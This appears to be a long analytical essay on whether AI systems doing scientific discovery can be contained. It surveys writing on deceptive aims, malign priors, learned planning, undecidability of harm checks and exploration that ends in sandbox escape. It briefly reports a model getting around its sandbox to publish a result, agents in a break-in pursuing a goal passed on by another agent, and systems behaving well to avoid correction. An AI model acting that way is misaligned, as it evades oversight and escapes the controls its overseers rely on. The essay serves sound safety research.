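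They also imagine a system, trained to make money legally, that steals from a bank account, gets caught, and receives a penalty. Training might teach it to value honest business, or it might leave the aim of making money untouched and add a filter that rejects actions that look like theft. The two possible systems would behave alike until the one with the filter thought of hiring someone else to steal. A system that understood the training process might behave well to prevent its makers from correcting it.

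Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about a system's exact aims. But Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that aims have to be exactly right only if people want an AI system to reshape the future on its own authority. He wants systems that follow instructions safely instead. An image classifier may recognise cats differently from humans and fail on trick pictures that would not fool a person, yet still be reliable enough for ordinary use. He thinks the same could be true of a system that follows instructions for strange reasons.

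The motives Carlsmith has in mind concern actions, not their long-term outcomes. Someone who refuses to lie on principle will refuse even when this will predictably lead them to tell five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimise their lying would tell the first one. Carlsmith's ideal system similarly chooses actions by whether they follow its instructions now. It doesn't try to maximise how many instructions it follows over its lifetime, so it has no reason to resist being switched off. It could still spend years looking for a cure if people told it to, but that aim would come from the instruction, and another copy of the system might have a different aim.

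Barnett and Gillen anticipated rules of this kind. They point out that a ban on false statements is easy to get around by choosing which true things to say, and that a ban on actions that look like killing wouldn't slow down a determined murderer. A rule that closed these gaps would have to refer to results, such as whether the listener ended up with less accurate beliefs. Carlsmith grants that this is a real problem, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor" because when people block one harmful route, the system finds another much like it.

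Carlsmith also concedes that giving a rule the right weight is hard. Suppose a system values an ordinary database search at 10 and a stolen data set at 100, and sees a 2 per cent chance that any ordinary search counts as theft. If it gives the rule against theft a weight below 100, it steals. If the weight is above 500, it stops doing research, because 2 per cent of 500 is 10, which is all an ordinary search is worth. Any weight in between works. But if the stolen data became worth more than 500, no weight would both prevent the theft and allow the searches. Carlsmith therefore rejects absolute prohibitions, and would also limit the harmful options available to a system so that safety doesn't depend entirely on its motives.

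Byrnes thinks a very capable AI system could have mixed motives, caring about how it acts as well as about outcomes. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend, for example, cares about how they treat people and not just about where things end up, and may put all their intelligence and creativity into it. He therefore disagrees with the picture of a system that obeys rules grudgingly while looking for loopholes. This is one of his main disagreements with Yudkowsky, whom he reads as expecting such systems to care only about outcomes by default, though he notes that a commenter thinks this misreads Yudkowsky.

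He considers three possible reasons for that expectation. Systems that care only about outcomes might outcompete the rest, but he thinks one with mixed motives could be effective enough to stop rivals from emerging. A system might also abandon its other motives as it reflected on them, but he hasn't seen a convincing argument that it would. The third reason, which he takes more seriously, is that training selects whatever earns the most reward, and a system that pursued reward single-mindedly would earn the most. He suspects human brains avoid this because their reward systems respond to more than outward behaviour, but nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent for AI.

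Byrnes expects future systems that learn without imitating people to scheme ruthlessly unless someone solves this problem, so he does not side with the optimists. But he disputes that a system must either care only about outcomes or not pursue them at all. If he is right, discovery requires a system that can pursue outcomes, but the system can also care about how it achieves them.

### The 2021 predictions and the models of 2026

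In 2021 Yudkowsky thought a fairly shallow system might be able to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It would memorise a vast number of patterns by practising on proofs, and make up for its lack of depth by searching a great deal. He thought such a system might be safe. Ngo was more hopeful. He imagined a system trained only on theorems becoming far better than any human mathematician without having any goals in the outside world.

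Developers instead built general-purpose models, which have disproved the unit distance conjecture, proved local smoothing and found the spanning-tree algorithm. Close relatives of the model that found the algorithm have also designed proteins. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are highly capable at attacking computer networks. The same systems are now skilled at both mathematics and breaking into computers, as the red and blue cars would suggest.

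This supports Yudkowsky's prediction about what developers would build first, but not necessarily his explanation. These models learned from a wide range of human writing and extensive programming practice, so they may have learned to do mathematics and to attack networks separately. To find out whether learning mathematics makes a model better at attacking networks, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without mathematical problems and compare them. This also doesn't refute Ngo's claim that a narrow prover could work, since the leading developers chose to make general models. Whatever the explanation, a laboratory that wants to use one of those models can't assume that a system that is good at proofs will be weak elsewhere.

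A prediction from late 2023 has fared worse. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* held that language models were safe because they couldn't plot and plan as people do, and that this would also keep them from "stellar scientific discoveries". Language models have since proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. A defender could say that reinforcement learning gave them the missing ability, but then they should also have become more dangerous. The essay's standard for discovery was also the invention of whole new fields, which these proofs may not meet. Still, it now looks unlikely that a model must resemble a scheming human to discover anything important.

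A commenter on the essay suggested how the two limits might differ. A language model might be unable to plan much in the single pass through its network that produces each word, yet do difficult research by writing out its reasoning. If the writing faithfully recorded the reasoning, people could read any harmful plan before the model acted on it. The commenter gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate research while still unable to plan in a single pass. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher. Someone agreed that readable reasoning would be a great help but pointed out that developers were not on course to guarantee it.

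None of this establishes what goals the models have, if any. One model got around its sandbox to publish a result. It may have been too intent on finishing its task, or publication may have served some lasting goal. Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, thought that most of the bad behaviour seen by then came from recognisable motives, such as completing the task or being helpful. He had not seen a worrying case of an AI system acting independently to pursue a strange long-term goal. The agents in the later break-in at Hugging Face pursued a goal that no human had set, but they got it from another agent, so the evidence doesn't show that any of them had held it since training.

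A laboratory could learn more by ending a task early and offering the system something that would help only with a later task, such as extra computing time or a copy of a password. A system whose only aim was the current task should have no use for such resources. If it took them, and kept doing so when the laboratory changed the task and its wording, that would be evidence of an aim that outlasted its instructions. Declining would be weaker evidence that it had no such aim, because a system that had one and recognised the test would also have a reason to decline.

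## Whether new understanding brings new goals

Suppose a laboratory has trained a system with harmless aims, or none, and the system starts to learn things about the disease that no biologist knows. Barnett and Gillen discuss what a hard task demands of a system. In an essay he finished in October 2022, Benson-Tilsen asked instead what understanding does to the mind that gains it, and whether a mind can take in a great deal that is new and keep the values it had. He leans towards thinking it can't. If he is right, the staff can learn little about a system's aims after a discovery by testing them beforehand, and a search program that began with no aims might acquire some.

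He uses "values" very loosely, to mean almost any way the parts of a mind control one another or the world. The strength of the argument depends largely on how loosely one reads the word.

### Relying on an idea

Suppose one part of the laboratory's system understands protein folding and another part plans experiments. The planner needs a result it can use from the first part, such as a prediction or a recommended test. Because it doesn't understand folding, it can't tell a neutral answer from one slanted towards some goal. Benson-Tilsen accepts that a mind can check an idea by working it out again, as someone might rederive Kirchhoff's laws of electrical circuits by measuring circuits or by reasoning about electrons. But this takes a lot of work, and several versions of an idea might pass the same check.

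Benson-Tilsen also argues that an idea needs a mind to extend it. A computer can store an exact three-dimensional model of a coffee cup without being able to pick the cup up or tell whether a bowl would do instead. A person's idea of a cup is connected to those abilities, and the person keeps applying it to new cases. He infers that new understanding always comes with an agent. This may be an existing agent, since someone who has a new idea and absorbs it remains much the same agent. But if understanding arrives faster than the existing agent can absorb it, he thinks only a new agent could use it.

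Both arguments move from a weak kind of control, influencing what happens, to a strong kind, steering towards a goal. A weather forecast affects whether people carry umbrellas, but it doesn't have the goal of keeping them dry. Benson-Tilsen concedes that his own simplest example of control, a processor rearranging a list in order to sort it, may have nothing to do with values. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency separates the two kinds. If the folding part would give the same answers whatever the planner did with them, the planner depends on the folding part, but the folding part isn't steering it towards anything.

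The planner may also be able to check an answer it doesn't understand, as a verifier does in mathematics. The worry is therefore greatest in subjects like biology, where judging an answer may require the new understanding.

Benson-Tilsen's weaker claim, that understanding helps with more goals than the one that prompted it, is easier to accept. Scientists who studied radioactive materials out of curiosity, or in the hope of abundant energy, made nuclear weapons possible. Likewise, what the laboratory's system learns about folding would be useful to anyone who wanted to make a poison, but knowing how to make one doesn't create the desire to do so.

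### Goals whose terms stop fitting

Benson-Tilsen's best argument is that goals depend on the terms in which a mind describes the world, and new concepts change those terms. Goals depend on these terms because a goal ranks some states of the world above others.

Suppose the laboratory trained its system to make patients "clear" of what everyone took for an infection. Every patient in the training data either had both the symptoms and a positive test or had neither. The system then discovers that the test was detecting a misfolded protein, which some healthy people carry and some sick people don't.

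| | Symptoms | No symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Misfolded protein | Not clear | Undecided |
| No misfolded protein | Undecided | Clear |

Training settled two of the four kinds of patient. Each of the other two could be decided either way, so 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 versions of the goal fit everything the system learned. If the discovery involved a third yes-or-no feature, there would be eight kinds of patient, and training would still have covered only two, leaving 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 versions. The system could adopt any of these versions without anyone having changed its goal, and its earlier behaviour would not show which.

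Many conceptual changes don't do this damage. A system that keeps a room at 20 degrees needn't revise its goal on learning that heat is the motion of molecules, because the old term has an exact translation. Goals that rest on formal rules are even safer. Benson-Tilsen himself has pointed out that the chess champion Garry Kasparov keeps revising his understanding of a position as he plays, yet an onlooker can still guess that he will win. His new ideas don't change what counts as checkmate, just as new mathematical concepts don't change which proofs the verifier accepts. This fixes the task, though it doesn't guarantee that the system aims to do it. "Healthy" and "harmful" have no such formal definition, so a system that discovers drugs is more exposed to this problem than one that proves theorems.

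Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), arguing that valuing blueberries requires being able to refer to them, and that this ability is spread over the eyes, hands and memory. A mind therefore can't store the value in one place and leave it there while everything else changes.

Some values adapt to new understanding better than others. A person who values parliamentary government can want a parliament to decide next year's budget without having a view on what the budget should be, and can apply the same wish to questions nobody has thought of yet. But if a powerful new technology appears and the members can't understand it, control will pass to people who can. Similarly, a system that defers to the laboratory's staff may keep that aim however many new concepts it learns, but the staff still have to understand its discoveries well enough to make the decisions it leaves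 to them.

### Drift or conflict

Benson-Tilsen uses these arguments to show that an agent faces a dilemma when it gains new understanding. If it absorbs the understanding completely, its values shift. If it absorbs almost none of it, the understanding comes with a second agent that is in conflict with the first. An agent that wants to learn a great deal must therefore accept either a large shift in its values or a lot of conflict. In the laboratory, a system that absorbs the discovery about folding may change what it means by "clear", while one that leaves the subject to a separate program has to act on answers it can't check.

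He doesn't claim to have proved that absorbed understanding must change values, and he suggests how a system might avoid such a change. It could use its new understanding to identify possible actions, but take only those whose consequences have an unambiguous meaning in the old terms. With the patients above, it would give a treatment that left people with neither symptoms nor protein, since that satisfies all four versions of the goal. It would refuse a treatment that removed the symptoms but left the protein, since that satisfies only two. Some researchers are working on goals that would survive conceptual change more generally.

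This caution rules out a larger share of outcomes as the system learns more. With two yes-or-no features, one kind of outcome in four is clearly good, but with ten it is one in 1,024. A laboratory might accept that in medicine, where the clearly good outcome is usually the one doctors want anyway. A more serious problem is that a treatment can look clearly good in the old terms only because they leave out what is wrong with it. The system also relies on its new understanding to predict consequences. If the planner can't check the folding program's predictions, a rule about which predictions to act on won't protect it from false ones.

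The claim about conflict has a gap as well. Knowledge that the system doesn't absorb might sit in a table of protein shapes, which has no goals that could conflict with anyone's. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a table isn't understanding until somebody applies it to new cases. But the laboratory's own biologists could do that, in which case the second agent would be a person, though the work would be slower. He ends his essay by guessing that absorbing new understanding is desirable and that human values must somehow be compatible with it. He treats the dilemma as a reason to study how minds absorb ideas, and he doesn't prove that no mind can do so safely.

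### Whether a broad enough search finds agents

Benson-Tilsen doubts that the laboratory could avoid all this by using a search program without goals, because he thinks the program would probably acquire them. Harder problems require more understanding that isn't in the problem statement. He reasons that the more understanding a program has found, the more likely it is to be able to keep finding more, and that anything that does so almost without limit is a mind. He compares this with a debate about an idealised method of prediction called Solomonoff induction.

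Solomonoff induction considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. The probability of a sequence *x* is proportional to

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−length(*p*)</sup>

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and length is measured in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101, and only two programs matter. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 followed by ones. The shorter program has 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 times the weight, so the next digit is 0 with probability 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

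In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this way of weighting programs is malign, meaning that agents with their own aims would control some of the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains the argument using the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program that predicts this correctly simulates the person. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. This second program takes vastly longer to run but may be shorter to write, and Solomonoff induction ignores running time. A third simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and then simulate ours. Those beings could supply correct predictions until somebody was about to base an important decision on one, and then supply a false one.

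A program that turns deceptive doesn't have to be longer than one that stays honest. Nobody would have to write the deception into the program, because it would follow from the reasoning of the beings inside. As long as both programs have predicted everything correctly, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If they differ by 10 bits, the shorter one has about a thousand times the weight of the longer one, whichever of them is deceptive.

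Xu guesses that between 10 and 1,000 bytes are enough to specify a simple universe where intelligent life evolves. The observations that lead up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so the description of the extra universe would be a small part of any program that predicts them. The honest program also needs bits to specify which place in the universe holds the keyboard. Beings who cared only about influential predictions would look for such places themselves, so the program that contains them might not need those bits.

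One objection is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction, since that would require knowing which programs never finish. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist points out that the simulated beings couldn't run it either, or simulate anyone who did. They could study only practical approximations, and a practical method would favour programs that run quickly, which excludes slow simulations of whole universes. A commenter replied that manipulating a process doesn't require reproducing it, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. But the commenter conceded that a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing time would be immune, because no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives.

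Another objection is that the beings wouldn't know which part of their universe the program was reading. In the discussion of *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critic argues that the beings could guess no better than chance, however intelligent they were. Christiano answers that they could send messages through many likely channels at once. He adds that a camera on Earth is also just one of a vast number of things a program might read, and nobody built it for that purpose.

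In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) comes to accept that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that it fails in practice. It requires another universe that is simple, produces intelligent life fairly quickly and has enormous computing power, and whose inhabitants care a great deal about influencing worlds they can never visit. Moments that are easy to pick out as pivotal must also become rarer with time, because there are only so many short descriptions. If nobody interfered at one such moment after another, a predictor would gradually learn to discount the possibility.

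A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay proposed considering only programs below a fixed length and running time. This version can run on a real computer, and its total error, measured in bits, can exceed that of a good, fast program only by a limited amount. Someone else replied that a limit on total error doesn't rule out one well-timed lie. Assigning a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of error. An agent might need only one such mistake, and a limit of 500 bits would allow about fifty.

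Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the argument for malignness depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related danger for AI models trained to predict. If such a model assigned a high probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI, it might predict whatever that AI would choose to show it next. This could happen without any agent forming inside the model.

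A laboratory can't conclude from a predictor's perfect record that it has no aims. The argument gives little reason, though, to expect a narrow search to produce agents. In FunSearch's work on cap sets, for example, a function with hidden aims could have acted on them only through the points it chose. Training a large neural network on much of what people have written is a far broader search, but still much narrower than a search through all programs.

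### Networks that learned to plan

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this kind of worry to neural networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training searches for parameters that do well on a task, and the network it finds might itself work by searching for actions that achieve some objective, which need not be the one the developers trained for. This was mainly a theoretical concern at the time, but researchers have since found networks that learned to look ahead or plan without anyone programming them to.

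In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural-network chess engine. Leela normally combines its network with a separate search program, so they examined the network alone. They chose tactical puzzles whose single best line of play is hard to find without considering later moves.

To find out which activations in the chess network Leela mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces activations at one place in the network with those from a different run and measures the effect on the output. Activations on the squares of future moves were unusually important, and some parts of the network carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. A simple probe could also read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations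 with 92 per cent accuracy. That figure covers only positions where Leela finds a single best line, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play, though how much it did so varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier tests on puzzles whose solution the network seems to find partway through its calculation and then "forget". The paper attributes this to learned habits overriding the look-ahead. A laboratory that found planning inside a network therefore could not assume that the plan would determine what the network did, and a network whose behaviour showed no sign of planning might still contain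 the mechanisms for it.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of how the game responds to moves. They used probes to find representations of planning-related concepts, followed how plans formed, and confirmed that altering the representations changed the agent's behaviour. The plans appeared at the same stage of training at which the agent began to do better with extra time to compute. Its method resembled a search that works forwards from the current position and backwards from the goal at the same time.

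These experiments confirm that training can produce planning nobody asked for. But chess and Sokoban reward planning directly, so this result isn't very surprising. The plans also served the goals the networks were trained on, and none of the experiments found an aim beyond the game. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that a search for understanding would by itself produce an agent with goals of its own.

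A closer test would start from a network trained only to predict. Researchers could let its predictions affect the data it received next, and check whether they shifted to make that data easier to predict. If they did, and if they shifted back when the researchers changed the effect, the network would be choosing its outputs for their consequences. The test would be most informative if training had never rewarded such influence.

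### What agents must know and what knowledge implies

The best mathematical results linking agency to understanding show that agency requires understanding, which is the converse of Benson-Tilsen's argument. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a system must have learned an approximate causal model if it can still make good decisions after any of a large enough range of known changes in its surroundings. Such a model describes what causes what well enough to predict the effects of interventions.

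Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If she can diagnose these patients well without first experimenting on them, she must know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment they concern, such as classifying images, although Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended. Some of the "agents" in their proof are therefore programs that only attach labels, and these can understand a great deal about causes without trying to achieve anything.

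Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with systems that do act on their surroundings. They consider an agent that can achieve chains of up to *n* subgoals, with a probability at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible. They prove that an observer can work out how the world responds to the agent's actions just by watching which actions it chooses for different goals. If an action leads to a certain result with probability *P*, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

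√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

In the proof, an observer offers the agent choices. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time. The observer asks the agent to press one of two buttons and then try the door ten times. If the agent pressed the left button, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed the right button, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, pressing right succeeds 65 per cent of the time, and when *k* is 7, pressing left succeeds 62 per cent of the time. A good agent will therefore switch buttons between 6 and 7, from which the observer can infer that the door opens roughly seven times in ten. The agent couldn't have chosen so well without that information in some form.

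An observer can learn a lot about the environment's probabilities from the choices of even a mediocre agent, if that agent can handle long tasks. For *P* = 0.5 and an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate, chains of 101 subgoals bring the error in the estimate of *P* below 0.1, and chains of 10,001 bring it below 0.01. But an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its first action needs no model of these probabilities, because an observer can learn nothing about them from its choices.

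*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings or choose partly at random. Random choice makes the observer's estimate less precise, but the agent still has to learn about the world. Cifuentes also shows that the proof works with a much smaller set of goals.

All these theorems start from a capable system and conclude that it must contain a model. To show that discovery can't be safely contained, somebody would have to show that a system that has gained understanding must have goals, and that doesn't follow. Richens and colleagues count anything as a world model if it approximates the probabilities closely enough, so a printed table of them would qualify, even though a table has no goals. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to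 work out the best decisions for any goal about the things it describes. The same model would therefore serve a system with the goal of curing the disease or one with the goal of spreading it, so the model can't determine which goal a system has.

The theorems do support Benson-Tilsen's weaker claim that understanding makes other goals easier to achieve. Richens and colleagues note that the proof requires the agent to succeed at only a small set of simple tasks, and that the model it must learn for them could in principle be used to plan for tasks it never practised. A laboratory that trained its system on a few harmless jobs might therefore give it most of what it needed for harmful ones, except a goal and a way of planning for it.

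Developers can decide how separate to keep those parts from the model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a language model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. It then explores using this predictor separately from the agent and combining the two in one system. The first option shows that a model can predict consequences without being part of an agent. But the project aims to build better agents, and it argues that a capable general agent should be able both to predict and to decide.

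The theorems imply that a system without an accurate model of its sandbox and the people guarding it can't be reliably good at a wide range of long tasks involving them, which helps containment somewhat. Such a system can still do harm through a simple or lucky action, and the protection disappears if it learns enough about its sandbox and guards, even if its goals don't change.

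## Mathematical results on containment and learning

A system can make discoveries under containment only if it can be contained at all. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal publication 2021) that results in computer science already rule out containment for the most capable systems. Other theorems concern what a system can learn without acting, and whether it can explore safely when some mistakes are permanent.

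### Deciding whether a program is harmful

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

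Alfonseca and colleagues use this to show that no test can recognise every harmful program. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if *T* finishes. A test that recognised every harmful program would therefore determine, for every *T*, whether *T* finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory, and that the test must always give a correct answer. The definition of containment is equally strict, since a control strategy must stop a system when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. A laboratory that refused to run anything would fail by this definition because it would stop harmless programs as well as harmful ones.

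But a laboratory only needs to show that one program, which it can design for the purpose, is safe, rather than judge every program. For example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) could have only instructions that do arithmetic and write to its own memory. It could carry out any computation, so nobody could always predict whether it would finish. Yet it is easy to prove that it would never send an email, because it has no instruction for sending one. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same kind of fact when they assume in their proof that running *T* can't hurt anyone because *T* is isolated from the outside world.

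They discuss formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, but argue that it works only for highly restricted programs. They say such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless against problems like epidemics and poverty, which require information about the state of the world. That claim may be true of epidemics, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, and it isn't true of discoveries in mathematics.

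Today's language models always stop, because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each word and its developers can limit the number of words. The harder tasks in verifying a model are defining harm precisely and working out what its billions of parameters will do. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude from a similar theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build guarantees into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it stops, instead of trying to test arbitrary models afterwards.

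In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what a gatekeeper can establish with evidence that a machine can check. If a program ever performs a forbidden action, anyone who watches it for long enough will catch the violation. But no system of certificates can cover every program that never performs one. For example, a program might search the even numbers greater than 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved as of November 2026.

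Somebody would have to make a mathematical discovery to certify that program. A laboratory would have the same problem if it tried to prove its system safe by predicting everything the system would discover. The laboratory could avoid this by proving that the system has no means of performing the forbidden action, whatever it discovers.

A time limit makes every case checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. A gatekeeper can do better by not trying to classify every program. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle came from programs designed to defeat the checker, not from typical ones. This is less reassuring for an AI system that could write such programs deliberately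 than for ordinary software.

These theorems apply whether or not a program learns, so they give no reason to think that discovery itself makes a system harder to contain.

### Learning causes by experiment

An AI system would be harder to contain if it had to act on the world to make discoveries. Learning about causes sometimes does require someone to act.

Suppose biologists record two facts about each of a large number of cells. *X* is 1 if a certain gene is active, and *Y* is 1 if the cell contains a misfolded protein. The gene is active in half the cells, so *P*(*X* = 1) = 0.5, and the two facts agree nine times out of ten, so *P*(*Y* = *X*) = 0.9. If the disagreements are equally common in both directions, the cells divide like this:

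| | No misfolded protein (*Y* = 0) | Misfolded protein (*Y* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gene inactive (*X* = 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Gene active (*X* = 1) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The gene may cause the misfolding, so that *X* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and *Y* takes the same value as *X* 90 per cent of the time. Or the misfolded protein may switch on the gene as part of the cell's defences, so that *Y* is 0 or 1 with equal probability and *X* takes the same value as *Y* 90 per cent of the time. Both explanations produce the same table, so the biologists couldn't choose between them however many cells they looked at.

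They can activate the gene themselves, which sets *X* to 1. If the gene causes the misfolding, *Y* will be 1 with probability 0.9. If the misfolding activates the gene, *Y* will be 1 with probability 0.5, as before, because changing an effect doesn't change its cause. With 20 cells, the chance that at least 15 will contain the misfolded protein is about 99 per cent under the first explanation and about 2 per cent under the second. This matters for treatment because a drug that blocks the gene would reduce the misfolding only if the gene causes it.

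A hidden factor that affects both the gene and the protein could also produce the table. Like the second explanation, this one predicts 0.5 when the biologists activate the gene, so they would have to change *Y* as well to distinguish between the two.

Observation alone is sometimes enough to tell cause from effect. Suppose a lamp lights when either of two switches is on. The switches are independent overall, but when the lamp is lit and one switch is off, the other must be on. This pattern shows that the switches affect the lamp and not the reverse.

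Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculate how many experiments it takes to find all the causal relations among *N* variables when observation gives as little help as possible. In each experiment, the researchers choose some of the variables and set them at random, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The number depends on how many variables they can set at once:

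- one at a time: *N* − 1 experiments
- up to *k* at a time, where *k* is less than half of *N*: (*N*/*k* − 1) + (*N*/2*k*) log<sub>2</sub> *k*
- any number at a time: log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1, rounded down.

For 64 genes, this gives 63 experiments if biologists can set only one gene at a time, 19 if they can set eight, and 7 if there is no limit.

The last figure comes from repeatedly dividing the variables in half. For example, biologists could number eight genes from 000 to 111 in binary. In the first experiment, they set every gene whose first digit is 1. In the next two, they do the same for the second and third digits. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so in at least one experiment the biologists set one and not the other. If the two are still directly associated in that experiment, the gene that was set must influence the other. If they aren't, either the influence runs the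 other way or there is none. A fourth and final round, in which the biologists only observe, shows which is true.

These bounds assume that no hidden factor influences more than one variable, that each round provides enough data to remove statistical error, and that there are no feedback loops, although living cells have many. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that hidden factors would increase the number of experiments only moderately, to *N* or 2 log<sub>2</sub> *N*.

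Somebody has to intervene, but it needn't be the AI system. The binary schedule doesn't depend on the results as they come in, so the staff could carry it out by hand and bring the data into the sandbox. A more serious difficulty is that the theorem starts from a list of variables. If no biologist has thought of protein folding as relevant to the disease, it won't be on the list, and choosing experiments efficiently won't add it.

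A system can also read about experiments that other people have done. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the result of an experiment is still experimental evidence for someone who only reads about it. They also tested whether a system could learn how to experiment without running any experiments in training.

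They built causal systems of five variables. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. They trained a neural network only to imitate records of the expert. In all the records, the variable *D* had no influence on *E*, even indirectly. They then let the network act in systems where *D* was a major influence on *E*. It carried out the experiments, discovered the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy much more closely than they matched rules based on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a signal showed which five mattered, the network also experimented correctly on sets of five that it had never seen the expert test.

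Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. In their task, an object earns a reward for being unusual in colour, shape or texture, and the model has to find out which feature matters by changing objects. The model first saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features. It could then discover that the answer to a new problem was the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

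The causal systems were small, had no loops, and allowed only a few kinds of experiment. The training data also contained an expert's interventions, so the results don't show that a system could learn to experiment from observation alone. Even so, the laboratory's staff can teach a system a great deal about experimenting without letting it act during training, so they can't assume that a system doesn't know how to investigate its surroundings just because it has never acted. If it first investigates them once it is in use, its makers' earlier tests won't cover what it learns.

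### Exploring when some mistakes are permanent

A system that runs its own experiments may do something that it can't undo. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 every time. The other leads to what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where every reward is 0 from then on. If an agent doesn't know which action is which, no algorithm can guarantee that it will do well, because whichever action it tries first could be the one that leads to the trap.

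Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result about agents that learn to collect reward and become optimal in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In any such world, the agent's expected reward must eventually approach the best it could still get from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) had already shown that agents that look only a limited distance ahead can achieve this.

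Suppose an agent faces ten unmarked buttons, which it can press as often as it likes. Nine give different rewards, and the tenth destroys the agent. If it presses six different buttons at random, it has a 60 per cent chance of being destroyed and may still miss the button with the highest reward. It can be certain of finding the best button only by pressing all ten.

An agent that must do well in every computable world must keep returning to every plan it has the opportunity to try. If it gave up on a plan after a hundred attempts, it would do badly in a computable world that had behaved exactly like the real one until then, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward for ever. If a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred attempts, and at most about a 0.004 per cent chance of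 surviving a thousand. Destruction is therefore certain in the long run unless the agent loses every opportunity for it. Cohen and colleagues call this loss of opportunity incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that couldn't find any way to destroy itself would have lost most of its powers.

The proof assumes that, in the true world, the agent's expected reward does not converge to the maximum (the "No Heaven" assumption). If it did, the agent might have no reason to keep exploring.

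According to the theorem, any event that can be defined in terms of the agent's actions and observations either happens or eventually can no longer happen. If escaping from a sandbox is such an event, an agent that explored this thoroughly would keep testing the sandbox until it escaped or no way out remained. A flawed sandbox would fail, but the theorem does not rule out a perfect one.

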